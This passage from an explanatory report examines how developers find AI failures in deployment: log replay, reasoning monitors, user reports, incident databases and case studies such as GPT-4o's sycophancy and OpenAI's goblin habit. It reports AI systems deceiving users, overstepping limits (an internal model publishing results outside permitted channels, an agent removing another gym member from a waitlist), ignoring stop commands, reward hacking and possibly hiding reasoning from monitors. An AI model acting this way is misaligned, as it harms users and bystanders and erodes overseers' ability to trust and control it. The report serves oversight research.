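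A developer would not need a wide release just to repeat this study. In mid-2025 the average ChatGPT user sent fewer than four messages a day, so 100,000 users would send 200,000 messages, the size of the study's sample, in about half a day. A fairly small release would therefore be enough, though the messages would be less varied.

### The conversations left out

The 1.3 million conversations came only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also excluded the following:

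- Temporary Chats, which users choose when they don't want a conversation kept in their history
- conversations by OpenAI's employees
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations
- the API
- Codex
- conversations with attached files, which their software could not yet process

These omissions are not random, so they matter more than they appear from the numbers alone. The sample excludes a parent who asks about a child's medicine in another company's app, which uses the API, and one who uploads the leaflet as a file. People may well opt out or open a Temporary Chat because they are about to discuss something sensitive. Codex and the API include much of the long, unsupervised work in which a model can do damage before anyone reads its output.

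Increasing the sample size does not correct for this. The researchers say their rates best describe the filtered traffic, which is the right way to read all the figures above.

The researchers studied agents separately, using about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI's own employees. These sessions are harder to replay than chats because an agent may use tools hundreds of times in one session, and what it does next depends on files and websites that have changed since. Running an unreleased model on the live systems would risk causing the harm that the test is meant to predict.

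Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, earlier tool results and read-only access to some online services. They then showed a third model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The third model picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra material, and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when the simulator had all of it.

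That result is impressive, but it covers only one company's programmers. The researchers could use only sessions for which they had the complete state of the code, and they had tuned the simulator's instructions over eight rounds against the model that judged it. The result doesn't show whether the method would work for agents in hospitals or banks. The people who could supply those sessions are mostly business customers, whose traffic the main study excluded.

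### Replaying old public conversations

If recent private logs are so valuable, old public ones should be much less useful. Sheahan and Carroll tested this with WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free and agreed to publication. They took about 100,000 of the conversations at random, had five recent OpenAI models write a new final reply to each, and compared the failure rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

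The old conversations gave surprisingly informative estimates, 95% of which were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, for behaviours whose rates ranged over four orders of magnitude. In Williams and colleagues' version of the test, which used three models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private logs. WildChat also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in actual use, although its users wrote their messages more than a year before the model came out.

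The WildChat estimates were less accurate for comparing models, which is what a developer deciding on a release needs to do. They correctly predicted which of two models would show more of a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, somewhat better than the 50% expected by chance.

Sheahan and Carroll associate six kinds of failure with agents, including lying about tools, fabricating facts and claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. They found errors for these about 37 times as large as those for the other categories. A gap that size is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. A few extreme errors may explain the discrepancy, or the two averages may be of different kinds. It is easier to believe that the errors are larger for agent-like failures, by whatever amount. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations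 they used had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% contained only a greeting, so these conversations gave a model few opportunities to misuse a tool.

By the rule of three, a sample of 100,000 replies will reliably include a given type of failure only if it occurs in at least about 0.003% of replies. (The GPT-5.4 audit has a similar threshold only by coincidence, because it requires ten examples from a larger sample.) WildChat therefore doesn't help with very rare failures either.

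It suggests that, for ordinary conversation, a developer gains only moderately from fresh messages from hundreds of millions of users. A public collection two or three years old gets within a factor of two or three on average. Current logs are much more useful for failures involving tools and long tasks, some of which are in the traffic that OpenAI left out.

Outsiders can also use WildChat to examine models whose logs they can't see. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 of its prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned replies. They acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may have flagged too few replies from other OpenAI models. Outside researchers usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid that reasoning from the grader, the average error rose only from 3.6 to 4.0 for misalignment but roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty.

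### Whether anybody reads the logs

Critics are right that most conversations go unexamined if examining means that a person reads them, but a developer can learn from a conversation that nobody reads. A company may store it, run an automatic monitor over it, include it in a sample for closer study, or have a member of staff read it. Each step covers far fewer conversations than the one before, and a failure captured at one step can still be missed at the next.

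Developers may not be permitted to study every conversation they store. OpenAI's researchers did not use business customers' conversations, though these may be on the company's servers. Before analysing the conversations they could use, OpenAI automatically removed account identifiers and information that could identify a person, and it published only aggregate results. These measures protect users, but they also mean that a researcher who found a dangerous answer in such a sample could not warn the person who had received it. The researcher also could not easily connect that person's conversations over several weeks to see whether things were getting worse.

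Automatic monitors can cover many more conversations. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that monitors found GPT-5.2 Thinking to be deceptive in 1.6% of real traffic. The monitors checked the model's reasoning in large samples from an A/B test, in which some users receive a new model while others keep the old one. OpenAI therefore had evidence from real use before it released the model to everyone.

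How much deception a monitor finds depends heavily on how its makers define deception. The later study's eight deception-related rates for GPT-5.2 add up to about 0.95%, which is an upper limit on the combined rate because some replies may fall into more than one category. That study used different graders, later conversations and somewhat different definitions from the earlier one, so both figures could be right. But a developer that compared them would conclude that deception had fallen by two-fifths when perhaps nothing had changed.

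A company can monitor nearly all traffic when it controls the whole system. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitors more than 99.9% of the traffic from the coding agents its staff use, and human reviewers see only the interactions that look problematic.

Developers tend to use human readers last, to check what an automated monitor has flagged. In one search of ChatGPT traffic for reasoning about how the model was being graded or overseen, OpenAI had people confirm the flagged replies, about 0.03% of those sampled. In a sample of 300,000 replies, that would mean about 90 confirmed cases, which one person could read in a day or two. This is an efficient way to verify the monitor's flags, but it cannot show what the monitor missed, because nobody reads the other 99.97%.

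The objection holds for human reviewers, but it overstates the limits of machine grading. Machine grading of a sample will usually be enough to find a failure that somebody has defined and that occurs at least once in 100,000 replies. If a failure is rarer than that, or no grader has instructions to look for it, the logs may contain thousands of examples that nobody finds.

The monitors also depend on being able to read a model's reasoning. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly, leave out important steps or learn to hide their intentions. Most of the deception categories would then be harder to grade, even in logs the company had scanned in full.

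### A small group under close watch

OpenAI learned about some of its most serious new failures differently, through limited staff use of a long-running model that it described in July 2026. Among other unwanted actions, the model went outside the limits set for it. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, retrained the model and added safeguards. It then restored access for a limited group.

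The model had a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, but each session gave it hours to run into an obstacle and try something else. The company could also see everything the model did. Many individual actions looked acceptable, and the problem became clear only from the whole sequence. A grader that judges one reply at a time, as in the June study, would probably have passed most of these actions.

OpenAI responded by building a monitor that follows an entire session and can pause it and alert the user. The company tested the monitor by re-creating a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The test is weaker than it sounds because a model doesn't necessarily misbehave again when someone re-creates the situation, and because OpenAI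 was assessing its own safeguards. OpenAI also reports that it saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access.

The incidents also led to better tests. OpenAI found that when it trained the model to do better on tests derived from them, the model behaved more safely in actual use. Some of the trouble arose because the model became worse at remembering its instructions as a session went on, and training it to remember them helped. In this case, the company had few users and complete records, and it found at least part of the cause within a few months of seeing the failure.

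Even with limited use, some consequences reached beyond the company. In one case, the model had instructions to share its results only on OpenAI's internal messaging system, but it also published them on a public website. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but several people outside the company had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

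## What users, journalists and outside researchers report

A developer that reads 200,000 of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages sees one in 12,500, but users read most of the replies they ask for. If they report the failures they see, the number of people watching for failures increases with traffic, while the developer has to hire more readers to enlarge its own sample.

### From a bad reply to a usable report

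A developer learns of a failure from a user only if the user notices that something is wrong, recognises it as a fault in the system, reports it, and keeps enough evidence for someone else to check. The parent who asks in Kazakh about a child's medicine and gets the adult dose could fail at any of these steps. Without a leaflet to check the dose against, the parent won't notice the mistake. A parent who does notice may assume they described the tablets badly. A parent who blames the chatbot may look up the right dose without reporting the error, or report it a week later without the wording, the date or the name of the model.

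These chances multiply. Suppose one user in ten notices the failure, one in ten of those blames the system, one in fifty of those reports it, and half of the reports include usable evidence. One failure in 10,000 then produces a usable report, a slightly higher share than the developer finds by reading 200,000 messages a day. At ChatGPT's volume, a one-in-a-million failure would lead to a usable report about every four days. At ten million messages a day, it would take almost three years to produce one.

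This is probably the best argument for mass use, because here more users make a failure easier to detect as well as more frequent. But the four chances are invented, and the real ones are hard to determine. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected public reports of AI misbehaviour and concluded that, without the developers' internal monitoring data, nobody can determine how much goes unreported. A developer could estimate the reporting rate for a known failure by estimating its frequency from a random sample of logs and comparing that with the number of complaints. The rate would surely differ from one failure to another, because almost everyone will notice if an agent wipes their hard drive, but nobody will notice that a chatbot recommends one brand of running shoe 52% of the time.

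### How the delusional conversations came to light

In March 2025, people sent OpenAI's leaders puzzling emails. The senders didn't realise they were reporting a failure, so someone at OpenAI had to work that out.

The classifiers OpenAI had built by 2022 probably would not have flagged the problem first, because a long, friendly conversation about a new theory of physics may contain none of the content they were designed to detect. OpenAI may have added other classifiers by 2025, but its leaders still learned of the problem from messages they received.

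The New York Times told the story of Allan Brooks, a small-business owner in Canada who in May 2025 spent three weeks talking with ChatGPT, which convinced him that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential. The article stunned Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, according to Wilkins in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*. Adler obtained the transcript from Brooks and published an analysis of it in October. The conversation was a million words long, Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*.

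Adler used classifiers that OpenAI had helped to publish, so it is harder to argue that the company could not measure this kind of behaviour, although it would still have had to decide to look for it. His analysis is weaker evidence that the classifiers would have found Brooks among hundreds of millions of other users, because Adler already knew that the conversation had gone badly. To use the classifiers as an alarm, OpenAI would also need to know how often they flag a chatbot that is only encouraging a student or helping somebody plot a novel.

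On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published an estimate of how common such conversations were. According to the estimate, which Raicu quotes in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, about 0.07% of the users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. OpenAI's chief executive had recently put weekly users at 800 million, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people. The estimate describes what users write rather than how the chatbot answers, so it is not a failure rate. Some of these people would have been ill even if they had never used ChatGPT.

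The estimate does show that the warning signs were fairly common. At one message in 10,000, a random sample of 200,000 messages would contain about twenty with these signs. If the rate was similar in the spring, OpenAI had examples in its traffic every day and could have found some in a modest sample, if the people or programs checking it knew what to look for. Even a trial with 10,000 typical users would have included about seven people who showed these signs in a week.

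Advocates of wide release can fairly say that mass use produced the evidence of this failure. The harm built up over weeks between a chatbot and particular people, and it would be hard, and unethical, to reproduce this in a laboratory. Mass use also led to many emails about the secrets of the universe, which were harder to dismiss than a single email that looked like the work of a crank. Critics can reply that the evidence was already in OpenAI's own logs. The company lacked a definition of the failure, which the emails and newspaper stories helped to supply. It could then measure the failure in its logs, as it did in its 2026 study of deployment simulation.

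### What the affected users' logs contain

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They recruited some participants through a survey they publicised from September 2025 to January 2026, and others through the Human Line Project, which supports people whom AI has harmed emotionally. They excluded eight logs in languages other than English, some they could not easily process, and any that showed no sign of delusion.

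The 19 logs contain 391,562 messages. If the users wrote about half of them, they averaged roughly 10,000 each, which would take the average ChatGPT user of mid-2025 more than seven years to write. Some exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a chatbot within months. Around half of the logs include pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and around half include discussions of whether the AI was sentient. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o, which was known for flattering its users.

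Moore and colleagues listed 28 behaviours and had a language model check every message for them. These are some of the results.

| Behaviour | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Chatbot gives the user or the conversation grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot restates what the user has said to show understanding | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot presents itself as sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
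| Chatbot claims that other people admire the user | 3.6% of chatbot messages |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |

The most alarming results concern a small number of messages. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and it encouraged or helped with self-harm in 9.9%. Users wrote about harming other people in 82 messages. Moore and colleagues say in one part of the paper that the chatbot encouraged the idea in a third of these cases, but in another part they put the figure at 17%.

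The labels are good enough for broad totals but not for judging single messages. When the researchers checked 560 labels by hand, the model agreed with the majority of human readers 77.9% of the time. Two researchers also read every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal flags but only 82 of the 133 violent ones, so more than a third of the violent flags were wrong, even in conversations the researchers had selected because something had gone badly wrong. False alarms would make up a much larger share of the violent flags in ordinary traffic, where far fewer people threaten violence.

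The study also has no comparison group. Chatbots also restate questions and praise ideas for people who come to no harm, and Moore and colleagues warn against using their list to sort delusional conversations from healthy ones. They found that after a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. That might mean romantic talk keeps people online, or that people who stay online for hours are more likely to get into romantic talk.

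The logs are limited evidence about other victims, because someone had to realise that the chatbot had done harm and then give strangers an extremely private record. A person who still believes in the faster-than-light drive has no reason to answer a survey about chatbot harm. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot, so someone else must have supplied that log.

Doctors can sometimes report harm from chatbots that patients can't report themselves. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes that identified 38 patients whose mental health a chatbot may have harmed. The review could include patients who saw no fault in the software, but only if they had reached a psychiatrist and someone had mentioned the chatbot.

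Outsiders who have such logs can build tests from them. *DelusionEval* (2026) describes a test made of 589 distinct conversation histories, based on the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals. Researchers give each history to a current chatbot and check whether its next replies show the same behaviours as the original chatbot's. Current chatbots still show these behaviours. The method resembles deployment simulation, but it uses conversations that users donated instead of a company's private logs. A few donors provided enough material for a test that any developer could run before its next release.

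### Apparent scheming in public posts

When users catch an AI system misbehaving, many post a screenshot instead of contacting the developer. Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, searched the social network X for such posts that showed *scheming*, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from those of the system's developer or user. Their total also includes "scheming-related" behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

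The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that named an AI system, used words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post with its images and scored the evidence out of nine. A score of five meant clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour for which an innocent explanation was less plausible. Of the posts it read, 895, or about one in 205, scored five or more. After the researchers merged posts about the same event and removed laboratory experiments, 698 incidents remained.

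Most of the 698 incidents were minor or only partly documented; 516 scored exactly five, and only one scored eight. In that incident, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, then published a blog post shaming the volunteer maintainer who had rejected the code. Other users described an agent that kept deleting emails after several commands to stop, and a chatbot, Grok, that for months invented ticket numbers and review queues for a user's suggested edits.

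People can fake screenshots, though not conversations behind a share link, and they can attach misleading stories to real screenshots. To keep out false reports, the researchers instructed the scoring model to mark down jokes, promotional posts and unclear context, to choose the lower of two scores when unsure, and to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. They also looked into the background of some incidents but did not try to confirm all 698 with the people involved. The matplotlib case is unusually well supported because both the maintainer and the agent's owner published accounts.

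The researchers also compared the model's scores with those of two experts on 52 posts. The model agreed with the experts' consensus slightly better than the experts agreed with each other, which shows that it can apply the scoring rules. But the researchers had picked the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour, so this agreement is little evidence of how often the model produces false positives in the full collection. If it wrongly gave a five to just one in 400 of the 183,420 posts, about 460 of the 895 high scores would be mistakes, yet a test on 52 posts would most likely contain no such error.

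### Why more posts do not mean a higher rate

The number of incidents rose much faster than the number of complaints about AI.

| Count | First month | Last month | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Separate incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |

The comparison makes it unlikely that the rise came from people complaining more about AI in general. The increase from 65 to 319 is also far too large to be chance. But the researchers had no count of uses, so they could not calculate a failure rate. If people gave agents five times as much work in March as in October, the number of incidents would rise about fivefold even if the agents behaved no differently.

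An increase of that size is plausible. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list several agents and agent-like models released during those five months, and other organisations were quickly adopting OpenAI's agent Codex over roughly the same period. Reporting habits could also have changed. An agent leaves a written record of commands that makes a persuasive screenshot, so a move from chatbots to agents would produce more posts that score five even if misbehaviour were no more common. The researchers acknowledge these explanations and say their method cannot reliably track changes in models' propensity to scheme.

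The Centre now publishes regular counts through its Loss of Control Observatory. It recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, bringing the year's total to 1,664, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site. The July figure is nearly double June's, but slightly below the 319 incidents that the earlier paper counted in the month to 12 March. If the Observatory still counts in the same way, the number fell by half between March and June and then recovered. AI systems' behaviour is unlikely to have improved and worsened so quickly, so the count probably follows product launches, news and what people on X find interesting.

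The posts are most useful for showing that a failure can happen. Before this collection, most evidence of agents escalating their own permissions or deceiving their users came from experiments, and sceptics could blame the artificial scenarios. A few well-documented cases from ordinary work answer that objection, even if hundreds of the others are doubtful. The posts can't show how often these failures happen or why. An agent that deletes the wrong folder may have misunderstood the instruction, and the same could be true of many of the more serious incidents in the collection.

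### Incident databases

Several organisations keep public lists of AI failures, but most rely on press reports. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, which covers many kinds of harm, added 148 incidents from May to July 2026. The Observatory covers a much narrower subject but recorded 464 in June and July alone. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of their own incidents in the AI Incident Database. They explain that the press favours events that are new, moving or deadly, and that an event can take days to months to be listed.

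The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a larger incident monitor, which lists about 18,712 incidents and hazards and also draws on news articles. The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a proportion of all AI news, although they seem to be getting more attention. But that proportion depends on the total number of stories about AI, so it would fall if newspapers ran more articles about AI companies' share prices.

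Entries also represent such different things that their total means little. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), which has a summary written by a language model, records the Centre's whole collection of nearly 700 cases as a single event. The same monitor includes CrowdStrike's experiment on DeepSeek-R1, although it was a planned test and the entry records no harm to any particular user.

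MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database in a standard way, and a pilot study that compares eight models with expert reviewers. Better classification can help people search the reports, but the tracker will still omit incidents that nobody reported and overrepresent newsworthy ones.

Companies can report failures that no journalist would see. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled by a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's recent safety reports, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two that companies shared anonymously. Anthropic may have seven times as many entries as OpenAI only because it published more, so the counts are not a reliable measure of how often each company's agents misbehave. METR warns that companies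 may have missed, or chosen not to report, much worse incidents. Ranking companies by incident count would therefore penalise the most open ones.

### Which failures go unreported

Public reports over-represent striking failures. A user who loses years of photographs because an agent deleted the wrong drive will post about it, and other people will repeat the story. This bias is partly useful, since developers should care more about a deleted drive than a clumsy sentence. But some dangerous failures are not striking. An agent that copies a password to the wrong place and carries on working may do more damage than one that crashes, yet give users no reason to report it.

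Failures that please the user are among the least likely to be reported. People in a delusional conversation often enjoy it and may rate it highly, so a developer that relies on user ratings could mistake the harm for success. Having more users makes this worse if the developer trains the next model on those ratings.

Some failures go unreported because the conversations are private. Few people want to publish a conversation about an illness, a marriage or a crime, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that professionals who use AI at work may be unable to post what they see. OpenAI's main study of its logs left out business customers, so agents that work unsupervised on confidential business are hard to observe through either public posts or log studies. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that most of the Observatory's incidents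 in 2026 come from software developers, but these include only developers who noticed the problem, were free to post about it and had an account on X.

AI failures sometimes harm people other than the user. Eastern Eye describes an Australian gym member whose agent removed another member from the waiting list for a popular morning class so that its user could have the place, apparently without the user's knowledge. The user could read what the agent had done, but the person who lost the place would have seen only that the class was full.

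Individual users can't report a failure that is visible only as a pattern across many conversations. A programmer who received vulnerable code because an instruction mentioned Tibet could complain about the code, but not about the pattern linking it to Tibet. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no clear case of *unfaithful reasoning*, in which a model's written reasoning differs from what actually produced its answer, and they suggest that such cases may be too subtle to notice outside an experiment. A lack of public reports is therefore weak evidence that a failure doesn't occur.

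Reports of harm also leave out people whom a chatbot helped, so they are not enough to judge its overall effect. *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, a forum discussion, includes the complaint that people often mention chatbots encouraging suicide but never mention a study in which 3% of the users interviewed volunteered that a chatbot had stopped them from attempting it. The study used data from late 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and those users may have been wrong about what stopped them, but a collection of failures would have left out their accounts entirely.

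Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their collection with Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients can report suspected reactions to medicines. Investigators use clusters of these reports to decide where to look, since a single report can't prove that a drug caused a symptom. For chatbots, the next step would be to search the logs for the reported behaviour and divide the number of cases by the number of conversations, which only the developer can do. Moore and colleagues therefore want companies to share anonymised records of harmful conversations with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which nobody reported any harm.

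## Case reports: from the first complaint to the cause

Complaints and logs can establish that a failure happens, but someone still has to find the cause. In four cases between 2024 and 2026, developers had to respond publicly to failures that users or staff had noticed. OpenAI offered an explanation for one eight days after it began releasing the faulty update, but took more than five months to explain another. Anthropic needed about six weeks to find, fix and explain three overlapping faults. Google doesn't appear to have published a cause for the fourth.

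### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored users' feedback and its own measurements over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) reported widespread complaints that ChatGPT was supporting even delusions and destructive ideas.

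Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small number of ChatGPT users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who try out each model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were mostly worried about tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree) in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company weighed the staff's concerns against the good results and released the update.

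The A/B test counted thumbs up and thumbs down, preferences between two replies, and how much people used the product. People often like being agreed with, so flattery looks like an improvement on those measures, and a larger test would probably have produced the same result more precisely. After the full release, users described in words what was wrong, and OpenAI had 500 million of them a week, according to its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Mass use clearly helped here, but a few thousand volunteers might have said the same thing if OpenAI had asked for their opinions. OpenAI has since planned an optional "alpha" phase of that kind for some updates.

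OpenAI first blamed the flattery on paying too much attention to short-term feedback, then gave a fuller account three days later. During reinforcement learning, it scores a model's answers with several reward signals, and the April update added one based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The update also gave the model fresher data and changed how it used its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

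OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment. It is plausible, since the company knew what it had changed, but still tentative. OpenAI could test it by retraining the model without the new reward signal and checking whether the flattery disappeared, but its account describes no such experiment.

OpenAI didn't need to be right about the cause to act. The flattery had increased just after an update with a known date, and the company still had the old version, so it could undo all the changes at once. This kind of failure is about the easiest to stop. It also wasn't rare, since users noticed it within a weekend.

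The rollback removed only what the update had added. The puzzling emails to OpenAI's leaders had begun in March, before the update, and Allan Brooks's delusional conversation took place in May, after the rollback. Whatever led ChatGPT to encourage those users was apparently present at both times, so comparing the update with the previous version could not have revealed it.

### The goblin habit

Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is probably the most complete account any developer has given of tracing an odd behaviour to its source.

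Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began checking the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The company didn't think this was especially alarming.

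One goblin in a reply is harmless and may even be charming, so a user who saw one had little reason to complain. The change was visible only in the totals, as a slight bias towards one brand of running shoe would be. Goblins are far easier to measure than such a bias, because a computer can count a word without a grader or a definition of misconduct, and with a negligible false-positive rate. But somebody had to think of counting "goblin", and one curious researcher did.

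In March 2026, users and staff noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked again, this time comparing groups of users. ChatGPT then let users choose a personality, and the system prompt for one of these, "Nerdy", asked for playful language and warned against self-seriousness. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy replies therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other replies. OpenAI reasoned that if the models had simply picked up an internet trend, the mentions would have been spread more evenly.

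This step did not require enormous traffic. Suppose one reply in 10,000 mentioned a goblin before GPT-5.1. A sample of 200,000 replies from before the launch would then contain about 20 mentions, and a sample of the same size from after it would contain about 55, a difference far too large to be chance. If two-thirds of those 55 came from Nerdy, it would account for about 37, compared with the one or two expected from its share of the traffic. A chatbot with a thousandth of ChatGPT's users could supply a sample of that size in a few hours or days.

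The prompt explained part of the habit, but not why the goblins were becoming more common from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected its training. It used Codex to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. One reward signal, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, scored the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets that the company examined. The signal may have rewarded the creature words themselves or playful writing that happened to contain them, but training would have the same effect either way.

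This did not explain why goblins also appeared in replies to people who had never chosen Nerdy. OpenAI measured how often the creatures appeared at successive points in training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had spread from replies with the prompt to replies without it, although some other part of training that affected both could also have caused the parallel rise. OpenAI says the habit likely spread because the company reuses some of a model's answers as examples for later training. A habit that one reward encourages can then end up in the examples that teach the model how to write in general. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

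OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often after that. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees who tested it in Codex noticed at once, and OpenAI added an instruction telling the model not to mention them.

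The timing suggests a weakness in iterative deployment. OpenAI had evidence of the habit in November, but a model it released the following spring still had it. Nobody was in a hurry because people found the goblins funny, and a dangerous habit would surely have received more attention. But if a developer starts training a new model before it has explained a fault in the current one, the new model may well inherit the fault, and the developer will then have to suppress it with instructions.

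OpenAI found the mistaken reward in its training records, which no number of users could have supplied. Users helped mainly by complaining about something else. The same model's calculator hacking, which OpenAI also blamed on a reward, was even harder for users to notice.

### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

A chatbot can fail even if nothing is wrong with the model. In August and early September 2025, many people complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Some suspected the company of reducing quality at busy times to save money. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company never does this, and the complaints came from three separate faults in the systems that run the models.

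| Fault | Began | Effect | Models | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers | Sonnet 4 | Deployed from 4 September |
| A wrong setting on some servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, obvious errors in code | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | By 2 September |
| A fault in a compiler, the program that prepares code for the chips | 25 or 26 August | The most probable next word sometimes went missing | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 to 12 September |

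The first fault at first sent 0.8% of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which Anthropic was preparing for a version of the model that could take in much longer texts. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests among servers, which increased the error. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

Users began to report problems in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had persisted and become more frequent.

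The early reports were hard to interpret, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose users complain about one in 1,000 ordinary replies and one in 100 replies from the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, total complaints rise by only 7%, which could easily happen for unrelated reasons. If 16% do, complaints more than double. More users would make the 7% rise more certain statistically, but wouldn't show that a fault caused it. If Anthropic had sorted the complaints by the server that produced each reply, short requests on the long-text servers would have had ten times the normal complaint rate from the start.

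The errors were also unevenly distributed. Once the system had sent someone's request to a wrong server, it tended to send their later messages there too. Some users therefore kept getting poor responses while others saw nothing unusual, so their reports conflicted. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the affected period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. On Google's cloud service, less than 0.0004% of requests to Claude were misrouted.

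Anthropic normally checks a change with standard tests, tries it by hand and releases it to a small group first, but its tests missed the problems users were reporting. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A model that writes one wrong word in a long calculation may correct itself and score almost as well, while a user sees a strange and clumsy answer. The company also ran too few tests on the live system, where a fault in directing requests would show up.

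Privacy rules then slowed the search. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers couldn't just look up bad replies and work backwards. Protecting users in this way makes failures that people don't report especially hard to trace. But the privacy rules don't account for most of the delay. A record of which server handled a request need not contain any of the user's words, and Anthropic says it also failed to connect the surge in complaints on 29 August with a change its engineers had made that day.

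### A fault that changed when engineers looked at it

The compiler fault took the most work to trace. Claude picks each word at random from the most probable candidates. In December 2024, engineers had found that the software for one kind of chip, Google's TPU, occasionally dropped the most probable word, and added a workaround.

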